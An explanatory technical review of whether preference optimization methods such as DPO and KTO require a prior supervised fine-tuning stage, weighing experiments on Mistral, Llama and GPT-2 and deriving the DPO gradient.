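# Whether preference optimization needs a supervised fine-tuning stage first

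## The two training stages and what it would mean to need the first

Developers first train a large language model on a very large collection of documents to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). This pretraining produces a base model. Turning a base model into an assistant that answers questions usually takes two more stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on example answers. Then, in preference optimization, they train it on judgments about which of two answers is better. There are practical reasons for this order, but Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, points out that not every preference objective mathematically requires it. Researchers have therefore tried to drop SFT, shrink it, and combine it with preference optimization.

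### What a base model does with a question

A base model continues text. In the simplest case, described in the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, a user types "The capital of the United States is" and the model continues until it emits an end-of-sequence token or reaches its length limit. A question is harder to continue because in ordinary documents an answer, another question, or a list of exam options may follow it.

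*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, includes sample outputs from the base model GPT-3. When given a short function and a question about the purpose of one variable, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote three more story requests in French. Fortune (2022) described the same behaviour in response to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old.

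The researchers chose those prompts to illustrate a point, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. So GPT-3 can do the task, but not reliably. Better prompting closes part of the gap with InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the later training as a way to unlock what GPT-3 could already do. If that is right, the job of SFT might be small enough for some other kind of training to do instead.

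### What SFT changes

The unit of SFT data is a demonstration, one prompt $x$ with one example answer $y$. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi_\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its adjustable weights $\theta$ (the literature calls it the policy), $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the set of demonstrations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so this is the pretraining loss applied to different text. However, as TU Berlin's *Instruction Tuning and Chat Models* explains, only the response tokens count towards it. The loss falls as the demonstrated answers become more likely,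 and it has no term for bad answers.

For a chat model, the demonstrations use a chat template, a fixed layout of special tokens that mark who is speaking and where a turn ends. A typical template has one marker for the system's instructions, one for the user, one for the assistant, and another that closes each turn. The markers differ between model families, and a base model has usually had little or no training on them. SFT therefore teaches the model both to answer a question and to close the answer with the right marker. The closing marker matters because a model that does not emit it keeps writing after a good answer.

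### Preference optimization: RLHF and DPO

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The older way to use such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues first ran SFT with about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, a network with weights $\phi$ that gives an answer a single score. The training assumes that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the language model to maximize

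$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ now supplies prompts only. The first term rewards answers with a high score. The model being trained produces those answers itself, so it can learn only from answers that it sometimes writes. If it almost never writes a good one, training has little to reinforce; researchers call this the cold-start problem.

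The second term penalizes the trained model for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is frozen and is usually a copy of the starting model. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ measures this drift as the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The setting $\beta$ (beta) multiplies the divergence, so a lower $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it was trained on, and because without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

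The same paper introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses the form of the best solution to this objective to do without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. Write $h_\theta(y)$ for the log-ratio of an answer, $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which measures how far that answer has become more likely than it was under the reference model. The DPO loss is then

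$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

with $\mathcal{D}$ now a set of preference pairs. The loss rewards raising the log-ratio of the chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected one. The drift penalty has no term of its own any more; as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) puts it, the constraint is implicit in the use of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

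At the start of DPO, the model being trained and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, however good or bad the starting model is. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, a common value, and training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5. The loss falls to about 0.31. It would fall to the same value if the log-probability of the chosen answer dropped by 5 and that of the rejected one dropped by 15, because DPO rewards the gap between the answers, whereas SFT rewards the probability of the good answer itself.

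Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that people apply "RLHF" to several overlapping methods. Strictly, RLHF refers to methods that use a reward model and reinforcement learning. Preference optimization is the broader term, which also includes DPO and related methods.

### Three meanings of "need"

The InstructGPT pipeline uses the SFT model in four ways. It is the starting point for reinforcement learning and the reference model in the penalty, it supplies the initial weights of the reward model, and it generated most of the answers that labelers compared. A statement that preference optimization "needs" SFT could be about any of these uses, and in the literature it tends to combine three claims that can be true or false independently.

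- The phase claim: a separate SFT phase has to finish before preference training begins.
- The likelihood claim: some part of training has to push up the probability of good answers directly, but this can happen in the same phase as preference training, even in the same loss.
- The reference claim: the frozen model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ must already follow instructions, because a penalty for moving away from a base model is a penalty for moving away from a model that often fails to answer.

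The obvious experiment is to run preference training on the same base model with and without SFT beforehand. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) did this with Mistral 7B in *Zephyr*. They trained one copy with DPO directly and another with DPO after a pass of SFT over roughly 200,000 demonstration dialogues. If the copy without SFT had done as well as the other, the result would have counted against all three claims. It did much worse, but that cannot show which claim is true, because skipping SFT removed both the separate phase and all direct likelihood training, and also left a raw base model as the reference.

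Single-stage losses test the phase claim on its own because they keep the likelihood training and drop only the separate phase. ORPO, for instance, adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss. If a method like this matches the two-stage pipeline, the phase claim is false and the likelihood claim is unaffected. ORPO also has no reference model, so its success would at least show that the reference claim doesn't hold for every method.

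The natural way to test the likelihood claim is to reduce the number of demonstrations towards zero and see where performance breaks down. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) split fixed budgets of up to 20,000 examples between the two stages, with SFT shares from 100% down to 0%, and in some runs also tried 10% and 1%. The demonstrations still came in a separate earlier phase, so these runs show how much supervision helps but provide little evidence about when it has to happen. Starting reinforcement learning directly from a base model is a stricter test, since it can leave out likelihood training on example answers.

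Testing the reference claim requires changing $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ while keeping the starting model fixed. Ouyang and colleagues did this once, replacing the SFT model in the penalty with raw GPT-3. But they reported the result only in connection with lost performance on standard language benchmarks, where the change behaved much like a stronger penalty, so it is weak evidence either way. A milder test is to lower $\beta$ when training from a base model, which reduces the reference model's influence without replacing it. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried this.

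In the original DPO recipe, when no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues make a reference model by maximizing the likelihood of the chosen answers in the preference data. This removes the need for separate demonstrations, but the recipe still includes a phase of likelihood training and uses the resulting model, not a raw base model, as the reference.

The preference pairs in these experiments seldom come from a base model. The Zephyr run without SFT learned from answers by a pool of existing models, including Claude and Falcon. The maths pairs in *Balancing the Budget* came from a Llama 3.1 8B checkpoint that the researchers had already fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations. "No SFT" in such studies means no SFT on the model under test, which may still get some of the benefit of supervision through the preference data.

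### What dropping a stage would save

Rafailov and colleagues observe that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Raghavendra and colleagues' prices for synthetic data support this. Using GPT-4o, they paid $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference annotation. Their figures for human work are less conclusive. They cite $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a preference judgment, so a demonstration costs between 0.75 and 1.5 times as much (the paper says between one and two times, which doesn't match its own figures). The demonstration price comes from a 2021 paper about building benchmarks, so it probably understates the cost of a careful expert answer.

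Saving compute is a weaker reason to skip SFT. For the largest InstructGPT model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, compared with 60 for the reinforcement learning stage and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples in about an hour on hardware that rents for $1.75 an hour, at a cost of less than 0.02 cents per example.

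The effort of tuning is harder to estimate, because each stage has its own learning rate and number of passes over the data, and these choices interact. Tunstall and colleagues used a peak learning rate forty times smaller for DPO than for SFT, and found that after more than one pass of SFT, longer DPO training made the model worse. Raschka would instead leave out preference optimization if the SFT model already meets its targets on held-out tests.

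### The measures

Six measures recur in the experiments.

| Measure | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 160 questions in eight areas, half of them follow-ups to the other half | GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10; the score is the mean |
| AlpacaEval 1 | 805 single questions, mostly about being helpful | GPT-4 compares each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model; the score is the win rate |
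| AlpacaEval 2 | The same 805 questions | GPT-4 Turbo is both judge and opponent; the length-controlled win rate estimates the result if both answers were equally long |
| ArenaHard | 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots | A strong model compares each answer with a baseline model's answer |
| IFEval | Prompts with checkable instructions, such as a minimum word count | A program checks whether the answer complies |
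| GSM8K | Grade-school maths word problems | A script compares the final number with the correct one |

The first four depend on a language model as judge. Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 in this role favours both models trained on its own outputs and long answers that may be wrong. In their study, GPT-4 also scored the answers used to build the preference pairs, so a model trained on those pairs learns what GPT-4 scores highly and is then evaluated by GPT-4. Length control removes part of this bias but does not correct for style. Judge bias is probably too small to explain a collapse in the score when SFT is missing, but a difference of a few points between two working methods could easily come from length or phrasing.

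IFEval and GSM8K don't use a judge, but they cover much less. Style can still affect GSM8K scores. Depending on how the script finds the final number, it can mark a correct answer wrong because the format is unexpected, and format is one of the things a model learns in SFT.

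## Experiments that remove the supervised stage

If a model trained without SFT performs poorly, that is evidence only against the recipe used, because another loss or a higher learning rate might have worked. The best-known result is a failure of DPO in a study that used settings suited to refining a model already trained with SFT.

### The Zephyr ablation

Tunstall and colleagues trained the base model Mistral 7B in four ways. The demonstrations came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. For each prompt, they used the answer GPT-4 scored highest as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Each training stage made one pass over its data.

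| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.76% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the top-ranked UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.54% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% |

SFT was worth far more than DPO here. Without it, the model lost nearly two points on MT-Bench and 55 on AlpacaEval. Adding DPO to an SFT model gained 0.36 on MT-Bench and 0.42 on AlpacaEval, and the AlpacaEval gain is smaller than the uncertainty of about 1.2 points on each score. (The released Zephyr model, which had three epochs of DPO, reached 7.34 and 90.60%.)

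A second round of SFT, on the chosen answers in UltraFeedback, lowered both scores. Tunstall and colleagues write that it had no impact, but the seven-point drop on AlpacaEval is well outside the error margins. The chosen answers therefore didn't help the SFT model as demonstrations, while DPO got a small benefit from contrasting them with rejected ones. The experiments don't include SFT on those chosen answers starting from the base model. That run would have been the closest match to the DPO-only run, with the same prompts and chosen answers and only the loss changed.

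### A model that answers and doesn't stop

Tunstall and colleagues conclude that models "are not able to learn at all" from feedback without SFT, and they title an appendix "SFT is a required step before DPO". The transcript in that appendix supports a narrower claim.

In the MT-Bench question, you have just overtaken the second person in a race and must give your position and that of the person you passed. The DPO-only model and the model that had SFT before DPO both answered correctly, in the same words, that you are now second and the other runner is third. But the DPO-only model then printed the template's markers for system, user and assistant over and over.

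The follow-up question replaces the second person with the last person. The DPO-only model put you last and the runner you had passed second to last, which is backwards, and again ran on into template markers. The model with SFT put you one place ahead of the last runner and worked through an example with ten people. (Neither noticed the catch, which is that nobody can be behind the last runner.)

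So the DPO-only model could answer a question but couldn't end its turn. A base model would do the same if it treated the prompt, which was laid out like a chat log, as a document to continue. DPO probably did little to correct this because the chosen and rejected answers in chat data normally end with the same closing marker, so comparing them gives little information about when to stop. SFT, by contrast, raises the probability of that marker in every demonstration.

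It is unclear how much of the lost score comes from this fault. If GPT-4 saw the whole output when it judged an answer, the trailing markers could have lowered the score even when the model answered correctly. On MT-Bench they may also have hurt the follow-up answer, since the first answer normally becomes part of the prompt for the second turn. This effect on the follow-up can't explain the whole drop, because AlpacaEval has no second turn and scores there also fell enormously. An easy test would be to cut each output at the first stray marker and have GPT-4 score it again, but Tunstall and colleagues report no such test.

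They also give no score for Mistral 7B before any training, so their table doesn't show whether DPO alone improved it, or by how much. The DPO-only model's win rate of 30.76% against text-davinci-003 is poor, but it still gave the better answer in nearly a third of comparisons. Its MT-Bench score of 4.76 is also well above the 2.75 of StableLM-Tuned-α, another 7-billion-parameter model, which did have SFT.

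### Unequal data and learning rates

The runs differ in training data and possibly learning rate, as well as in whether they include SFT. The SFT-only model learned from about 200,000 dialogues, and the DPO-only model learned from preference pairs on about 64,000 prompts. If the ablation used the settings stated for the main runs, the peak learning rate was $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for SFT and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for DPO.

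DPO made more updates than SFT because its batches were smaller. With 32 pairs per batch, one epoch of DPO takes about 2,000 updates. SFT used batches of 512, so it made around 400 updates if each dialogue fills one training sequence. With the optimizer used here, the size of an update is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives a crude measure of how far the weights could move. This product is about 0.008 for SFT and about 0.001 for DPO.

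Such a low learning rate makes sense for a finishing step. But one epoch of DPO with these settings barely changed the AlpacaEval score of a model that could already hold a conversation, so it would be surprising if the same step had turned a base model into an assistant. These four runs leave open whether DPO at a higher rate, or for longer, would have succeeded. They do show that someone who keeps the standard DPO settings and deletes the SFT stage should expect a bad chat model.

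### KTO, a loss without pairs

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, report that a different loss can do without SFT. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. A KTO training example is one prompt with one answer and a label, desirable or undesirable. Using the log-ratio $h_\theta(y)$ from the DPO loss, the value of an answer is

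$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y) - z_0\,]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,z_0 - h_\theta(y)\,]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

and the loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$ depending on the label. These two weights set how much desirable and undesirable answers count, and both are normally 1. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model. Computing it exactly would require sampling answers during training. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt in a small batch with the answer to another prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero.

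With $\beta = 0.1$ and both weights at 1, every example starts training with a loss of 0.5, because $h_\theta$ and $z_0$ are both zero. If the log-probability of a desirable answer rises by 5 and $z_0$ does not change, the loss on that answer falls to 0.38. If the model gets this rise by making all sorts of text more likely, whatever the prompt, $z_0$ rises too, and if it rises by the same amount, the loss stays at 0.5. This is meant to push the model to learn what makes the answer suitable for its prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that $z_0$ can be fixed at zero when KTO follows SFT on the same desirable answers, but that it must be estimated when training without SFT.

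KTO also differs from DPO in that it rewards making the good answer itself more likely, which matters for a base model. In the earlier case, where the chosen answer loses 5 in log-probability and the rejected one loses 15, DPO gives the same reward as when the chosen answer gains 5 and the rejected one loses 5. Under KTO, with $z_0$ at zero, the first case raises the loss on the desirable answer from 0.5 to 0.62. The average loss over both answers still falls to 0.40, but in the second case it would fall to 0.38. KTO's incentive to make the good answer more likely is weaker than SFT's, since $\sigma$ flattens out and everything is relative to the reference model.

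### The claim about scale

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the losses on two families of base models, Pythia (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and the original Llama (7, 13 and 30 billion). The training data combined three public sets of human feedback. SFT used a subset of the chosen answers in the same data as demonstrations, so it had no extra prompts or better answers to learn from. This removes one of the problems with the Zephyr comparison. They then used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers on held-out prompts with the answers that SFT would have used as targets.

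KTO alone was competitive with SFT followed by KTO on Llama 13B and 30B, and no other method tested could skip SFT this way. KTO alone also beat DPO alone at all three Llama sizes, significantly at 7B and 30B, and it matched SFT followed by DPO. On the Pythia models, KTO and DPO didn't differ significantly. "Competitive" here means that the win rates are close, with error bars for 90% confidence, which doesn't show that SFT adds nothing.

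DPO without SFT failed much as it had in the Zephyr transcript. The models rambled, invented whole conversations and wrote far longer answers, whereas KTO without SFT kept the average length about the same. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may explain KTO's success. The difference in length probably also explains some of the measured gap, because they asked GPT-4 to judge helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness, and a model that invents the user's next message does badly on conciseness even if its first paragraph is good.

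The learning rate probably doesn't explain the difference between the losses, because it put KTO at a disadvantage. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran every method at the default DPO rate unless they noted otherwise, but they found that KTO usually works best at two to ten times that rate.

The KTO paper reports similar results for a newer base model, Llama 3 8B. After training on UltraFeedback, KTO alone had a length-controlled win rate of 11.25% on AlpacaEval, against 10.59% for SFT followed by KTO. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the model scored 65.26 without SFT and 65.15 with it. On GSM8K it did worse without SFT, scoring 57.92 against 60.20. $\beta$ was tuned separately for the two recipes (0.10 without SFT and 0.05 with it), so the comparison was fair to both. Because the model has only 8 billion parameters, these results suggest that "sufficient scale" is the wrong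 description of when SFT can be skipped. The condition given in the paper's introduction, that the pretrained model is good enough, fits better.

In the same set of scores, KTO reached 18.86 on AlpacaEval and 76.42 on GSM8K when it started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The paper's own SFT stage added almost nothing to KTO's results, but Meta's full post-training raised them a great deal. Meta's training went beyond SFT, so this doesn't show that better demonstrations would have produced the same gain. But the claim that SFT adds nothing to KTO is as much about the particular SFT data as about KTO.

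### Why the reference model might matter more to DPO

The KTO paper also contains a theoretical reason for DPO to depend on its reference model. Suppose raters disagree about two answers to a prompt, with a share $p$ above one half preferring answer $a$ and the rest preferring $b$. The ideal solution to the DPO objective still makes $b$ more likely than $a$ if the reference model favours $b$ by more than a factor of

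$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 58. The probabilities of two answers often differ by this much, because the probability of a whole answer is a product over all its tokens. A KTO update with equal weights raises $a$ relative to $b$ regardless of their probabilities under the reference model. An SFT model can have the same problem as a base model, though presumably less often. The argument applies only where labels conflict. If all raters agree, the factor has no upper limit and DPO's ideal solution matches their preference.

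Ethayarajh and colleagues tried dropping the reference model as well, by treating it as if it gave every answer the same probability. KTO's score fell from 53.5 to 47.5 on GSM8K and from 52.6 to 51.6 on BIG-Bench Hard. Ordinary DPO, with its reference model, scored 40.0 and 44.1. These scores come from training that started with the Zephyr team's SFT model, although Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the result as KTO working without a reference model or SFT. The scores are evidence that a loss can work without a reference model after SFT, but they don't show how such a loss would behave on a base model.

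### Four losses on the same base model

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B on about 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs with each of four losses, once from the base model and once from the Zephyr team's SFT model. All runs lasted one epoch at a peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, with $\beta$ at 0.1.

Two of the losses were DPO and KTO. IPO replaces DPO's logistic function with a squared error, so that training moves the gap between the two answers' log-ratios toward a fixed target and not beyond it. CPO omits the reference model and adds a likelihood term for the chosen answer.

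On MT-Bench, DPO and IPO scored below plain SFT when trained from the base model, while KTO and CPO scored comparably to models that had SFT. The model, the pairs and the learning rate were the same throughout, so a low learning rate can't be the whole reason DPO fails on a base model. KTO still produced a usable chat model at that rate, which is a tenth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for it. Among the original Llama models, KTO without SFT held up at 13 billion parameters. Mistral 7B is smaller than that, which is another sign that the quality of the base model matters more than its size.

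DPO and IPO depend only on the gap between the two answers. CPO has an explicit term for the probability of the good answer, and KTO rewards each desirable answer separately. One would expect this pattern if the likelihood claim were true and the phase claim false. The KTO result also counts against the reference claim, because a run that starts from a base model would normally use that model as its reference. But the pattern comes from four losses on one model, and $\beta$ has a slightly different meaning in each loss, so a better value of $\beta$ might have made DPO or IPO work.

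The results on standard tests look very different. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Training | GSM8K after SFT | GSM8K without SFT | MMLU after SFT | MMLU without SFT | TruthfulQA after SFT | TruthfulQA without SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.62 | 36.01 | 59.88 | 63.14 | 44.78 | 51.20 |
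| IPO | 31.31 | 19.86 | 59.87 | 62.44 | 41.37 | 52.28 |
| KTO | 34.72 | 42.15 | 59.53 | 62.31 | 45.90 | 52.98 |
| CPO | 27.89 | 34.19 | 59.14 | 62.61 | 45.10 | 50.04 |

SFT alone scored 26.76, 60.92 and 43.73 on the three tests. The model that skipped SFT did better in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The base model trained directly with DPO beat the SFT model on every test, even though it failed in conversation.

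These tests hardly require a model to behave like an assistant. MMLU and TruthfulQA supply the possible answers, and the usual scoring method checks which one the model assigns the highest probability. For GSM8K, the prompt included five worked examples. A model that never ends its turn can do well on all three, so the two sets of results are compatible. DPO from a base model may leave its knowledge intact without teaching it to converse like an assistant. Saeidi and colleagues attribute the better scores to skipping SFT. But they also list no scores for untrained Mistral 7B, so it's possible that preference training taught it little and that SFT on UltraChat made it worse.

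They also started from Mistral 7B Instruct, a version that already follows instructions. IPO then scored highest on MT-Bench, with 7.60, against 7.51 for DPO and KTO, 7.47 for SFT and 7.08 for CPO. It had been one of the two methods that failed from the base model. The Instruct model comes from a later release of Mistral 7B, which makes the comparison slightly less direct, but the reversal suggests that the gap-only losses work as long as something else has taught the model to converse, and that CPO's likelihood term is no advantage at that point.

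### Checks from 2026

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) seems to contradict all this. Feng and Yang trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. DPO alone reached 89.46% accuracy, and SFT alone reached 89.87%. DPO reached 89.77% after three epochs of SFT and 90.05% after nine. Each figure comes from the best epoch of a single run, and Feng and Yang treat the differences as descriptive only.

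The result has little bearing on chat models. The model in this task writes no text. A small added layer gives one score to "same meaning" and one to "different meaning", and the preference pair consists of the correct label and the wrong one. The loss that they print also has no reference model in it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\log P_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log P_\theta(y_l \mid x)\,]\big)$$

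If $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the correct and wrong labels, and these are the only two labels, the difference in log-probability is exactly $s_w - s_l$, and this loss becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta\,[s_w - s_l])$. The SFT loss for the same example, $-\log\sigma(s_w - s_l)$, differs only in lacking the factor $\beta$, which Feng and Yang set to 0.2. Judging by the printed loss, their "DPO only" run was therefore supervised training on rescaled scores, so there was little reason to expect it to do much worse. They give a similar explanation, that the preference signal closely resembles the supervised one in this task. In their other task, continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, the model does generate text, but they report DPO only after SFT.

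The exercise shows the difficulty with ordinary DPO. When only two outputs are possible, lowering the probability of the wrong one must raise the probability of the right one. But a language model has a vast number of possible outputs, so the probability taken from a rejected answer can go to any of them, including text unlike the chosen answer.

Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, extend the comparison to newer models. They trained six models, from an 82-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, on four datasets. They tested each method with and without one prior epoch of SFT on the same dataset, and averaged three runs per setting. As in the older work, DPO needed an SFT start to be effective, and DPO alone often failed to beat a large model that had only had SFT. ORPO, whose loss includes the ordinary SFT loss,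 depended less on the starting point.

The paper's main text describes this comparison without giving paired scores for the two starting points, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size. "Without SFT" here means only that a model had no SFT on the dataset in question. One of the six models, Dolphin 2.6 7B, had already been instruction-tuned.

Feng and Pilanci's own method, COALA, is a poor test of whether SFT is necessary. It freezes the language model and trains only a small network on top to estimate which of two answers people would prefer. Feng and Pilanci say that this estimate isn't a probability distribution over complete answers. It's hard to see how this training could teach a base model to end its turn, since the part that produces text doesn't change.

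Although ORPO tolerated a missing SFT stage, its length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 questions was below DPO's in all nine combinations of model and dataset in the main results. GPT-4 was the opponent and GPT-4o was the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback, the win rate was 12.91% for ORPO, 18.89% for DPO, and 7.41% for SFT alone.

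## The mathematics of preference losses on a base model

Saeidi and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with four losses. The two that failed without SFT were the ones that depend only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. The formula for DPO shows why such a loss might fail on a base model. It also gives a way to test the rival explanation that using a base model as the reference holds the trained model back.

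### The gradient of the DPO loss

Training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and the gradient gives that direction. For one preference pair, the DPO loss depends on the weights only through the margin

$$\Delta = \big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big] - \big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

which is the change in the log-probability gap between the two answers since the reference model. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma'(z)/\sigma(z)$, and because $\sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z))$, this simplifies to $-(1-\sigma(z))$, or $-\sigma(-z)$. Setting $z = \beta\Delta$ brings in another factor of $\beta$ from the chain rule. The reference model is frozen, so its two terms have no gradient, and the result is

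$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Rafailov and colleagues give the same expression in their main text. (The derivation in their appendix swaps the two answers inside $\sigma$, which would put the most weight on pairs the model already orders correctly.)

The bracket is an SFT step on the chosen answer minus an SFT step on the rejected one. The factor in front, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, is the weight of the pair. In SFT the corresponding weight is always 1. In DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, it starts at 0.05, because $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, and falls to 0.027 at $\Delta = 10$ and about 0.005 at $\Delta = 30$. If the model moves the wrong way, the weight rises, but never above $\beta$.

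Without the shrinking weight, the loss would keep pushing the two answers in every pair apart at full strength. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the language model degenerate.

### A loss that depends only on differences

If training lowers the log-probability of both answers by 20, the margin, the loss and the weight stay the same. DPO therefore does not require the chosen answer to become likely, or even to stay as likely as it was.

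*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which a model assigns a probability of 0.2 to the chosen answer, 0 to the rejected answer, and 0.8 to a third answer outside the pair. The model's DPO loss is zero, the lowest possible value. Its SFT loss on the chosen answer is $-\log 0.2$, about 1.6, and would reach zero only if the model always gave the chosen answer. If the third answer is the kind of rambling text a base model writes, only SFT penalizes it.

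This gap between the loss and the original aim of RLHF is general. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) proves that any model that maximizes the reinforcement learning objective for the best-fitting reward model also minimizes the DPO loss, but not the reverse. Some models that minimize the DPO loss do poorly on the objective that DPO is meant to optimize.

It may seem odd that the chosen answer can lose probability when the gradient includes a step to raise it. The reason is that both answers share the same weights, so the step that lowers one also affects the other. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out the effect of one small update. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities and $C$ for the learning rate times the weight of the pair. Then

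$$\text{change in } \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big)$$

$$\text{change in } \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) \approx C\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ measures how much the two gradients point the same way. If $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 9$ and the inner product is 5, the chosen answer's log-probability falls by $C$ and the rejected one's by $4C$, so the margin grows by $3C$. If the two squared lengths were swapped, both log-probabilities would rise. The margin can't shrink, because it changes by $C\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$.

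Yuan and colleagues show in simplified settings that the inner product grows as the two answers share more tokens. They found that the rejected answer often had the larger gradient, which is the case where both probabilities fall. When training on summaries of Reddit posts, they saw the two log-probabilities rise and fall together.

### Tokens that both answers share

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the same argument applies to each part of an answer. Any opening tokens the two answers share follow the same text, so their contributions to the gradient are identical and cancel.

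The marker that closes the turn is less simple, because it comes after different text in each answer. DPO raises its probability at the end of the chosen answer and lowers it at the end of the rejected one, but a base model needs to learn to close the turn whenever an answer is complete. If it learns this and the probability of the marker rises from 0.001 to 0.9 after both answers, the SFT loss on the chosen answer falls by 6.8, but the DPO loss doesn't change. This would explain why the DPO-only Zephyr model answered correctly and then ran on into template markers.

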